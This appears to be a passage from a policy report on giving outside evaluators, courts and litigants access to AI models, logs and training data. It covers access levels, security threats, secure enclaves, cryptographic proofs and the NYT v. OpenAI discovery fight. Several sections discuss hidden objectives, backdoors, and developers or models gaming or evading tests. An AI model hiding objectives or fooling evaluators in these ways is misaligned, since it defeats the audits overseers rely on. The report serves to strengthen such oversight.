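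The experiments tested access up to hidden layers, but not access to weights, training data or logs. For weights and training data, the main evidence is the auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite. The three teams that had both found the hidden objective, while the one team with only an API did not. This does not show whether the weights or the data alone would have been enough. Goyal and colleagues also cite research in which deception detectors with white-box access only weakly outperformed those without it, so the advantage of looking inside is not always large.

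### Naming the level

A decision must also describe the access precisely. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for testing dangerous capabilities, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to work.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about it | Working days | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query it, including saved and helpful-only versions; read its raw chain of thought; turn filters off | System prompt, topics in the training data, how well the safeguards work | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
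| 2 | Also retrain it on their own data and see word probabilities and filter responses | Also the developer's testing methods and tool settings | At least 20 | Large jumps in ability |
| 3 | Also see and change activations, retrain it with their own objectives and inspect the filters directly | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 | Step-changes in ability, or when the release decision depends on the result |

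Even level 1 goes well beyond what a customer gets. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer level 2 safely. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tested white-box methods on a closed model or had been given more than twenty working days. OpenAI's November agreements have since allowed more time, with six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo.

The labels can still mislead because reports define them differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, borrows the three levels but includes the weights and full training data in level 3. Charnock and colleagues' level 3 requires neither. A developer could provide the activations and retraining tools it calls for while keeping the weights on its own servers. A ruling that awarded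 "level 3 access" without defining it would start a new dispute. The levels also describe how deeply an evaluator can examine a model, but not how many models it can examine or over what period, which is what Apollo and OpenAI disagree about.

Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", which seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues. They give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, which is very hard for an evaluator to detect with queries alone, even with the full training dataset. But they accept some trade-offs. For instance, access to word probabilities lets an evaluator get a precise result from fewer samples, which partly makes up for having little time.

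The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because more queries helped with unfairness, where the model's outputs contained the answer, but not with manipulation, where the outputs alone were not enough. A decider can therefore ask whether a realistic number of queries could reveal what the claimant wants to know. If so, the parties can negotiate how many to allow. If not, a developer that offers only more queries is in effect refusing to let anyone answer the question.

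### What could go wrong

The security objection needs the same kind of detail. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops and consulted 39 experts in all, with support from Google, to work out which kinds of access make which attacks easier. These are some of their ratings:

| Access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | n/a | High | Low |
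| Reading model internals | High | n/a | Medium | High |
| Changing model internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing training data | n/a | Medium | Low | High |
| Seeing test data and results | n/a | Low | Medium | High |

A rating of "high" means the attack would be much harder without that kind of access. The ratings do not measure how likely a vetted evaluator is to steal or leak anything. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical.

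Letting an evaluator change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, because the evaluator could plant a backdoor or remove the safeguards. If the evaluator works on an isolated copy that the developer later deletes, these changes never reach customers. Sending queries is rated a "high" risk for bypassing safeguards, but that risk is new only if the evaluator asks for an unreleased or unfiltered model.

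Hurel and colleagues also describe a leak that followed from research access. In 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without adequate restrictions, and the full model, including the weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a good reason not to send researchers copies of a valuable model, but it does not justify refusing to let them examine the model on the developer's computers.

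Two further risks, stolen login details and accounts that stay open after the work has ended, apply to most kinds of access. Both have ordinary remedies, such as security keys and passwords that expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control they list, and make most of the procedural and contractual controls a joint responsibility. In a dispute, then, the party raising the security objection is often the one best placed to fix the problem. The matrix rates only the dangers of granting access, so a decider also has to weigh the danger of leaving a fault in the model undiscovered.

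### Evaluators have secrets too

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) define a "mutual privacy problem" as one in which the evaluator and the developer each need information that the other wants to keep private. The evaluator may need access to the model's internals. The developer may need to know that the evaluator is following the agreed rules and storing material securely. The easiest way to check is to watch the evaluator's work, but a developer that watches everything will also see the test questions.

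Test questions lose their value if they end up in a model's training data, because the model can then score well by remembering the answers. This can happen without any intent to cheat. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. Tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons may also contain dangerous information.

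A developer that knows the method can game it even without seeing the questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars used software to recognise the official emissions test and behaved differently on the road. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

However, if an evaluation team keeps a test secret, outsiders can't judge whether it was any good. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could check evaluators, and that less sensitive tests could be more open. They also discuss the objection that secrecy prevents developers from helping evaluators. After METR, then called ARC, had audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more if they had known its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a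 developer could provide much of this help without knowing the evaluators' methods, by giving them more access and information, even if the evaluators then had to rediscover some things the developer already knew.

That reply is convincing for a standard test that an evaluator wants to reuse. It works less well for an incident investigation like METR's, where the investigators could hardly have hidden their questions from the engineers helping them. A decider should protect the evaluator's methods when knowing them would let the developer change the result, and otherwise allow cooperation.

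### Remote access in stages

The simplest way to examine a model without obtaining its weights is to use it on the developer's servers. The developer opens a temporary account that allows only the agreed functions and records what the evaluator does. The evaluator might begin with queries, then ask for word probabilities or activations if the answers don't settle the question. An API can provide both, and can also let the evaluator retrain a copy of the model that stays on the developer's servers.

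The signals a developer sends sometimes reveal other information about the model. For example, evaluators can use word probabilities to work out details of its size and architecture, though Bucknall and colleagues think a legal agreement could deal with that risk. Providing this access takes fairly little work, mainly staff time to set up and supervise the account.

An evaluator who tests a model remotely can verify how it behaves, but not that it is the version the developer will sell. The developer has a motive to supply a different one, because the changes that make a model useful to customers may also hurt its test results. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works, but the evaluator would still have to trust the developer to attach the identifier to the right model. Goyal and colleagues' test for cheating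 has a similar weakness, since an auditor who sees only the answers cannot tell whether the developer has swapped them.

Remote access also gives the evaluator little privacy, because the developer can read every prompt sent to its servers. Some developers promise certain customers not to retain their data, but it is unclear whether an evaluator could check this. Because of this risk, the creators of ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning, kept their fully private questions from OpenAI's o3 model and used a "semi-private" set instead.

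A variation lets the evaluator write a program that runs on the private model or dataset and returns only the result. An author could use this to check whether a particular book was in the training data, but it would be much less useful to someone looking for harmful material they could not describe in advance. The developer has to read and approve the program first, which reveals exactly what the evaluator is looking for.

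### A supervised room

Logs, internal reports and messages are often easier to examine in a room at the developer's offices. The developer screens visitors, puts the documents on computers it controls, bans wireless connections on outside devices and provides an escort. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use such measures. Courts order similar inspections in lawsuits, and EU rules provide for secure environments where researchers can study platform data.

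The developer shows visitors the material itself, and they leave with whatever they remember, even if a contract forbids them to use it at another company.

In return, the examiners can read original documents, compare them and change their questions as they learn more. Of the methods here, this one best suits an investigation whose direction nobody can predict. The examiners still cannot be sure that the developer has put every relevant file in the room. At OpenAI, the METR investigators noticed gaps in their transcripts and received a more complete set only because they could come back.

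A room takes a good deal of staff time on both sides, and Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may not have people with the right experience to run it. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate the visit. The room also needs good software, because a large set of logs would be almost useless to researchers who weren't allowed to use AI tools.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from whoever operates the machine. It can run a secret test on a secret model without showing either side what the other has put in. The procedure that Trask and colleagues propose has six steps:

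1. One side rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. It can turn the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software inside and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This signed report is called an attestation.
3. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches software it trusts.
4. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the questions and scoring code. The chip encrypts everything it holds in memory.
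5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. Either can black out secret passages, provided that those passages use only functions from an approved list that cannot send data out.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

An early trial in 2024, involving Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, used the old GPT-2 model and five test questions. In 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a more serious pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model. The pilot used questions that no model had processed before, from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. Singapore's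 AI safety institute ran a second set of private questions.

The pilot showed that two organisations could carry out such a test, but the evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways. Some of the code that ran Gemini used Google's own functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or confirm that all of it used only approved functions. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not independently reproduce the exact operating system inside the enclave.

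In the pilot, Google also owned the cloud, so the cloud provider was the company from which the evaluators were hiding their questions. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. That is less reassuring when the provider has an interest in the test.

Physical attacks make the choice of host even more important. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, June 2025) said that memory encryption kept an enclave's data from physical attackers. That October, The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers with physical access to a server had extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves, including keys used for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can pass off an unprotected machine as a secure one. The researchers also used the keys to defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Google's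 pilot combined Intel's technology with an Nvidia chip. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that enclaves are not designed to resist physical attack, so users have to trust the cloud provider to guard the hardware.

Whoever hosts the machine might be able to break into it, which puts the test questions at risk if the developer is the host and the weights at risk if the evaluator is. An independent cloud company would be a better host, though both sides would have to trust it. If none is available, the developer should usually host the machine, because an evaluator can write new questions but nobody can take back stolen weights.

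Enclaves can prevent a developer from quietly substituting another version of a model after testing, a problem that remote access leaves open. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the attestation ties a test result to fingerprints of the exact model, test code and questions, and a public register stores the attestation. A customer's software can later check that the model answering it is the one that was tested. The attestation cannot show that the test was a good one.

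Schnabl and colleagues also measured the cost with a compressed version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar machine without one, and $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip. Most of the difference arose because their enclave could not use AI chips. They expected an enclave that could use them to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. Trask and colleagues, whose enclave used an AI chip, give an overhead of less than 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than measuring it themselves.

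Legal agreements and code review now take more effort than computing, according to Trask and colleagues, and every new test may need another round of approval. An enclave therefore suits a fixed set of questions but is awkward for an investigator who wants to follow up on a strange answer. The pilot was also limited to a single AI chip, while the largest models need many working together. Trask and colleagues leave the use of multiple chips as their next step.

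### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a statement is true without seeing the information behind it. To use one in an audit, the developer publishes a short code that commits it to a particular set of weights without disclosing them. The two sides agree on a calculation, such as the model's score on a list of questions. The developer runs it and produces a proof that the result came from the committed weights, and the evaluator checks the proof on its own computer.

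The developer reveals only the result, and the evaluator does not have to trust the developer's hardware or staff. In principle this is the strongest guarantee, but it covers only the calculation. It cannot show that customers are using the same model unless the developer also attaches proofs to the answers it sells. It also cannot settle a question that nobody can express as a calculation, such as whether managers ignored a warning.

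The main obstacle is that these tools are slow and expensive to run. Schnabl and colleagues describe one as "orders of magnitude slower" than their enclave, which was itself expensive. Charnock and colleagues think the tools need to become more efficient before developers can use them reliably on large models. For now, a developer that offers a proof instead of access to a leading model probably can't deliver one.

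Existing schemes also do little to protect the evaluator's privacy. Bucknall and colleagues examined two, one by South and colleagues and one by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, and found that both assume the developer can see the whole audit. They knew of no work on a cryptographic guarantee that a company running an API keeps no record of an evaluator's questions.

Their most practical suggestion is a neutral intermediary who could see both sides' secrets, check the evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know. This needs no new technology, but both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and the developer would have to give up some control. Still, the Google pilot shows how useful an intermediary could be even alongside good technical protection. Someone with permission to read Google's proprietary code could have told AVERI whether the code copied the test questions anywhere,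 without showing AVERI any of it.

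## Civil courts and demands for AI logs and training data

Lawsuits already have a neutral party, the judge, who can see both sides' secrets. In federal court, the judge can order a developer to hand over files, set the conditions for reading them, and punish the developer for disobeying. The copyright cases against OpenAI are the most thorough test so far of how well these powers work for chat logs and training data.

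### How a judge decides

Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires discovery to be relevant to a party's claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the material would help to resolve the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. In AI cases, unequal access usually favours disclosure, because only the developer holds the logs.

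A company that wants to keep evidence confidential can ask for a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence and what they may do with it. The company has to show good cause by identifying a specific harm from disclosure. Rule 26(c)(1)(G) then lets the judge order that a trade secret stay hidden or "be revealed only in a specified way". The company usually has to show first that the information is secret and that disclosure might do harm. The requester must then show that the information is necessary to the case, and the judge weighs that need against the harm.

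Courts usually order disclosure with conditions. The Supreme Court noted in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979) that trade secrets have no absolute privilege and that orders forbidding any disclosure are rare. Judges more often restrict the material to the other side's lawyers and outside experts. A newspaper's lawyers can then read OpenAI's records, but the people who run the newspaper's website cannot, so the newspaper gets its evidence and OpenAI reveals little to a business rival.

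In many federal courts, a magistrate judge handles pretrial disputes on behalf of the district judge and rules first. The losing side has 14 days to object, but the district judge can change the ruling only if it is "clearly erroneous" or contrary to law. To find a clear error, the district judge needs a "definite and firm conviction" that the magistrate judge made a mistake. Any further appeal normally has to wait until the whole case is over, long after the other side has read the files.

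### Twenty million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products. A dozen similar cases later joined it before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence.

In May 2024, the Times and other news publishers asked for chat logs related to their content to find out how often ChatGPT repeated their articles to users. OpenAI replied that it compressed its old logs, which left only details such as the date searchable. Finding every mention of the Times would have meant decompressing billions of conversations. The two sides agreed to decompress a sample, then argued about its size. According to a court filing of November 24 (OpenAI, 2025), the publishers proposed more than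 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI had kept tens of billions of conversations, so the sample contained fewer than one in 500.

In August 2025, the publishers picked the conversations from a list, and OpenAI began unpacking them and removing names and other identifying details. By October, it was clear that the two sides understood their agreement differently. The publishers expected the whole sample, but OpenAI proposed to search it and hand over only the chats that matched the publishers' work.

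OpenAI based its argument on the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were likely to involve their content, or 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI therefore claimed that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the alleged copying, and that handing it over would expose millions of people for no good reason.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in November to produce all 20 million chats. She did not discuss proportionality until December, when she refused to reconsider the order. She found that chats reproducing articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and that the rest were relevant because OpenAI had chosen to argue fair use. Fair use depends partly on whether the new product harms the market for the original, as National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains, so the court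 needs to know what people generally use ChatGPT for.

Wang called users' privacy concerns "sincere" but relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order already in force. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) reports that only the publishers' lawyers and experts could see the logs under that order. They could not disclose the contents without permission or use them commercially.

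These safeguards differ in strength. Shrinking the sample protects only the people left out of it. Removing names leaves the rest of each chat readable, and in an updated brief that December, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that a chat about someone's finances or immigration status is still private without the name. Sometimes a reader can also work out the name. In 2006, AOL released the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. Most of the protection therefore comes from the protective order. Ryan Kriger, a former FTC lawyer, told Bloomberg Law he couldn't imagine the lawyers trying to identify anyone. He is probably right, since they would risk their careers to learn something useless to their client.

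OpenAI had some good replies. It cited *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), in which the plaintiffs requested chats between a weight-loss app's automated coach and its users. Another judge in the same court ordered a keyword search and held that the plaintiffs were not entitled to the remaining users' chats because they were irrelevant. OpenAI also noted that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's chats with OpenAI's models. The Times had invoked the legal privilege that protects reporters' work, which most ChatGPT users cannot do, but some of the 20 million conversations presumably belong to reporters and lawyers too.

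The publishers objected that agreeing on search terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy. This objection is weak because opposing lawyers routinely exchange search terms, including elsewhere in this case. A better reason to refuse was that a plaintiff who receives only the results of the defendant's search cannot tell what the search left out, a problem that Data Privacy and Security Insider describes as "control-shifting". If OpenAI's search missed a lightly reworded article, the publishers would never know that the chat existed.

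Judge Stein upheld the orders on January 5, 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which an appeals court stopped the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations because nobody had first identified the relevant ones. Stein found the privacy interest weaker here because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. He also held that no authority required Wang to choose the least burdensome form of discovery or to explain why she had rejected OpenAI's alternative.

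The result is defensible, but the reasoning is thin in places. Someone who asks a chatbot about a divorce has not agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read the conversation. A judge who orders the disclosure of millions of strangers' chats should explain why a narrower order would not be enough, even if no precedent requires it. Wang could, for example, have let the publishers' experts run their own searches on all 20 million chats in a controlled system, then read the matches and a random 100,000 of the others. If a use makes up 10% of chats, a sample of 100,000 is large enough to estimate how common it is to within about 0.2 percentage points, which is surely precise enough for an argument about fair use. Because the review was so narrow, neither judge had to say what was wrong with such an arrangement.

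### What the publishers received

The most detailed account of what happened next is a motion for sanctions (penalties for breaking the rules or a court order) that the publishers filed in July (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The motion gives only the publishers' side, and OpenAI disputes it. But it quotes the judges' orders and hearings at length, and those passages carry more weight than the publishers' accusations.

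OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15, 2025, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per conversation. At a hearing in January, Wang said OpenAI had added layers of redaction "to the point that the data is unusable", after months of fighting over whether to provide it at all. OpenAI delivered a more readable version on January 22, twenty months after the publishers' request and close to the deadline for gathering evidence. According to the publishers, some of their own names and web addresses, which are obvious search terms, were still blacked out.

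The sample also differed from the one the publishers had chosen. They say that OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The replacements matter mainly if the missing conversations differed from the rest, and the publishers argue in their brief that they did. They also say the final sample under-represented conversations in which ChatGPT fetched news articles from the web to answer a question, which would make it least reliable on one of the most important points in the case.

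The deletions raise a further problem because Wang had ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected strongly to keeping chats that users had asked it to delete, and its duty to save new chats ended that September. The publishers allege that OpenAI never properly complied. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang said that whether and how OpenAI had followed her order was "an ongoing issue".

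OpenAI told the court in May 2025 that it had no system for searching a large set of logs for particular content and would have to build one. In January 2026, the publishers questioned its designated witness, Vincent Monaco, under oath. Wang found that OpenAI's lawyers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning with objections and that Monaco was inadequately prepared, so she ordered a second session. In April, according to the publishers, Monaco admitted that OpenAI could search its logs and had assembled 78 million conversations by June 2023, before any of the newspapers sued. OpenAI had already removed identifying details from these conversations by the time it argued about the cost of doing the same for 20 million.

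Wang had already ordered more disclosure in March, when she told OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. OpenAI said in May that the set of 78 million had been available for inspection since April 2025, on a machine it had set up for examining training data. If that is correct, the publishers spent months seeking files they could already inspect, because nobody had told them what the files were.

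The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs, to treat it as established that the full logs contained "substantial and systematic" use of their work, and to award them their costs. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It also said it had spent millions of dollars on discovery. It called its conduct routine for heavily litigated cases, as Mealey's reported in *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December.

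Whoever wins that motion, the dispute shows a weakness in Wang's original decision. She had to judge burden and proportionality largely on OpenAI's sworn description of its systems. Neither she nor the publishers could inspect those systems, and the publishers needed two rounds of testimony to challenge that description. A technical expert working for the court could have asked in 2024 which datasets OpenAI had already built.

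### The inspection room

Training data raises the trade secrecy objection more directly than logs do, because a rival would learn a great deal from a complete list of the data used to train OpenAI's models. In September 2024, the parties in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a California case brought by a group of authors, agreed to let reviewers inspect the data without taking it away. The inspection would take place at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. Reviewers had to show identification and sign a confidentiality agreement and a visitors' log. They could not bring in phones, cameras or computers. They could take notes by hand or on a computer that OpenAI supplied, but they could not copy any training data into their notes.

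The news publishers got a similar arrangement in the New York case. OpenAI said that September that it had no tools for searching the training data efficiently and proposed a "sandbox", which Wang described as a very tightly controlled environment. The sandbox was a single room in San Francisco with laptops that OpenAI provided. The law firms for the Times and the Daily News had no offices in the city, and the publishers' lawyers and experts flew across the country to use the room.

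The publishers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. OpenAI declined to install some of the software they had sent in advance and shut down searches that were still running. In November, its engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the two virtual machines, and the publishers had to redo some of the work. The publishers said at the time that they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. They then spent another three months negotiating over searches that OpenAI would run itself.

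A locked room protects data well, but searching a huge dataset requires working software and long, uninterrupted computing time, which the developer also controls. The California rules cover phones and notes in detail, although a crashed machine was more likely to cause trouble. An inspection agreement should therefore also specify what software the developer will install and by when, who will back up the results, and whether the visitors will get extra days if the system fails.

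OpenAI and the publishers swapped positions between the two disputes on who should do the searching. In 2024, the publishers told the court that OpenAI was "in the best position to search its own datasets", while OpenAI wanted the publishers to search them. A year later, OpenAI offered to search the logs and the publishers insisted on doing it themselves. Each side had practical reasons, since a list of articles is easier to match against training data than against ChatGPT's paraphrases. But both times, each side also chose the method that suited it, and a judge who hears only from the parties has little other information to rely on.

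### Source code, samples and weights

Judges sometimes refuse access outright. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2008), Viacom sued YouTube and its parent Google over pirated clips and asked for the source code of their search engine, partly to find out whether YouTube's search favoured pirated videos. Google denied that it did and said the code had taken more than a thousand person-years to write. Judge Louis Stanton refused the request. He wrote that the confidentiality order was thorough but "not as safe as nondisclosure", and that he would not put so valuable an asset at risk "merely to allay speculation". Viacom first had to show plausibly that Google's denial was false.

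In the same decision, Stanton ordered YouTube to hand over its viewing records, which totaled about 12 terabytes. The records showed the user's login name, the computer's internet address and the time for each viewing of a video. Viacom wanted to use them to compare the popularity of pirated and legitimate videos. Stanton called the privacy objection speculative, partly because Google had publicly argued that an internet address alone usually does not identify anyone. The order caused an outcry, and within two weeks the parties had agreed to replace the login names and addresses with substitutes.

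The court protected Google's code more than its users' viewing records, mainly because the records were directly relevant to an issue in the case, whereas Viacom only suspected that the code would show something. Wang's orders follow the same pattern, so a developer who wants to resist a demand should argue less about how secret the material is and more about what the claimant could prove with it.

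Stanton's rule for source code is harder to apply to AI. Viacom could have tested YouTube's search from outside by uploading videos and checking where they ranked. For some questions about a model, outside tests cannot provide even a plausible showing. Goyal and colleagues found that auditors who saw only the answers failed to detect manipulation.

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a case about song lyrics, music publishers and Anthropic argued over the size of a sample of Claude's prompts and replies. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ordered a sample of 5 million. She struck the part of the testimony by Anthropic's expert that cited an article with the wrong title and authors. Anthropic's lawyers said they had used Claude to format the citation.

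Sample size matters when the thing being sought is rare. At the rate the news publishers estimated for ChatGPT, a random sample of 5 million chats would contain as few as 50 matches, and an estimate of the overall rate would have a margin of error of about 28%. A sample of 20 million would contain at least 200 matches, and the margin would fall to 14%. A far smaller sample is enough to find out whether copying happens at all, so a judge could reasonably ask the claimant whether it needs to prove that copying happens or how often.

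Wang cited *Concord* in ordering OpenAI to produce its whole sample. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered its sample in that case, so the California judge had not had to weigh users' privacy. The distinction seems fair. *Concord* supports a decision about how many chats an expert needs, but it is poor authority for making a company disclose them over its objection.

No US court appears to have publicly ordered the developer of a leading closed model to hand over its weights. Copyright claimants have had little reason to ask for them, because the training data shows what a company copied and the logs show what the model produced. Stanton's reasoning would be a serious obstacle to such a request, since the weights are worth more than a search engine's code was in 2008. A judge would more likely order the developer to run the claimant's tests on its own machines, or let experts examine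 the model in a locked room. A request for weights is most likely in a case about harm, where a claimant has to show why a model behaved as it did and the transcripts alone do not explain it.

### Strong powers for few people

Litigation gives claimants much more power than OpenAI's contracts give its evaluators. Under Apollo's agreement, evaluators need OpenAI's approval for a substantive conversation with most employees. The newspapers' lawyers questioned OpenAI's representative under oath for two days, and when his answers were inadequate, Wang made him return. OpenAI could lose part of its defence at trial if it refuses an order from Wang, whereas declining a request from Transluce leads only to an unflattering sentence in a report.

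The judge is also independent of both sides and usually gives reasons. OpenAI got a second judge's opinion within two months of Wang's first order. On December 10, Wang refused to suspend her orders while Stein considered OpenAI's objection, so the company could not delay handing over the logs simply by objecting. But nobody can undo a disclosure if the reviewing judge disagrees with the order. That risk was tolerable here because the logs went to a few lawyers and experts under a protective order. It would be much harder to accept for a copy of a model's weights.

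Even so, these powers work slowly. The publishers first asked about training data in February 2024, and in July 2026 they were still arguing over whether OpenAI had answered honestly. The publishers count at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences. Such a delay would defeat a pre-release safety review. A copyright case can survive it because the copying has already happened and the court can still award damages.

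The cost of litigation also excludes most people. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that the Times has spent more than $28 million fighting AI companies in court, including a separate case against Perplexity. Even a researcher who could afford to sue would need a legal claim.

The confidentiality that makes disclosure acceptable to the developer also keeps the findings from everyone else. The newspapers' experts can analyse millions of conversations that outside researchers would also like to study, but the protective order bars the experts from sharing the data with other researchers or using it for unrelated studies. The public version of the sanctions motion also has large gaps. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the parties' public filings redact most of the testimony at the centre of the dispute, so readers know that the publishers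 accuse OpenAI of misleading the court but cannot read much of the evidence.

Some of this material becomes public. The public has a stronger right to see documents filed with the court in support of a motion to decide the case than documents the two sides only exchange with each other. In September 2026, both sides asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. That month, *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported on newly unsealed OpenAI and Microsoft records. In one, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". This is important evidence of how OpenAI viewed its own market, and no voluntary assessment had produced anything like it.

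Lawyers choose to file the evidence that helps them win. A journalist or researcher can ask the judge to unseal a filed document, but is unlikely to see evidence that was never filed. If the parties settle, much of that evidence may never be presented in open court. Protective orders also commonly require each side to return or destroy the other's confidential material when the case ends.

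## Criminal defendants, secret software and court-appointed neutrals

American prosecutors sometimes rely on secret software sold by private companies. A defendant who wants to challenge the result may ask for the program's source code, the human-readable instructions its programmers wrote, and the company may object that a competitor could copy it. Criminal courts must then weigh trade secrecy against the defendant's liberty. Two appeals courts disagreed about the same DNA program. A third let judges use a secret risk score as long as they also received written warnings about it.

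### One DNA program, two rulings

TrueAllele, made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, analyses DNA samples that are too small or too mixed for ordinary methods. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person did. Errors are hard to notice because a likelihood ratio has no known true value to check against, whereas a laboratory can check a breathalyser against a blood test.

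In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually called *Chubbs*, the California Court of Appeal refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's source code. Prosecutors had charged Martell Chubbs with a 1977 murder. One laboratory calculated that about one in 10,000 African Americans would have the DNA profile it found. TrueAllele then calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. Chubbs's lawyer asked for the source code to find out what assumptions the second figure relied on.

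Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics, objected that the company had spent millions of dollars over 20 years on TrueAllele and that anyone with the code could easily copy the program. Cybergenetics offered to run more tests on a limited set of data from the defence and to show the defence's experts how the program worked. It would not supply a working copy, which cost $60,000. The trial judge ordered Perlin to produce the code and offered a protective order. Perlin brought an encrypted copy to court, but the prosecution refused to hand it over, so the judge excluded the TrueAllele results.

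The appeals court reversed that decision. It required a "prima facie, particularized showing" that the code was relevant and necessary to the defence, and found the defence expert's statement too vague. The expert had said that access to the code was the only satisfactory way to check the analysis, but had not explained how he would use the code. The court also held that the constitutional right to confront witnesses did not entitle Chubbs to the code before trial. He pleaded no contest in 2016 and received a sentence of seven years and eight months, according to a presentation by Cybergenetics (2022).

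The same presentation compares nine calculations from the Chubbs evidence. They range from 10,000 to TrueAllele's 1.62 quintillion, and two versions of one rival program differ by a factor of about 1,700. All nine support the case against Chubbs, but they also show how much the strength of the evidence depends on choices made in the software, which his lawyer wanted to examine.

New Jersey's Appellate Division ruled the other way in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Police had arrested Pickett within a few blocks of a fatal shooting in Jersey City, and TrueAllele linked him to a revolver and a ski mask found along his escape route. New Jersey's courts had not yet accepted the program, so a judge had to hold a hearing on its reliability. Before questioning Perlin, the defence asked for the source code, test records, bug reports and change history.

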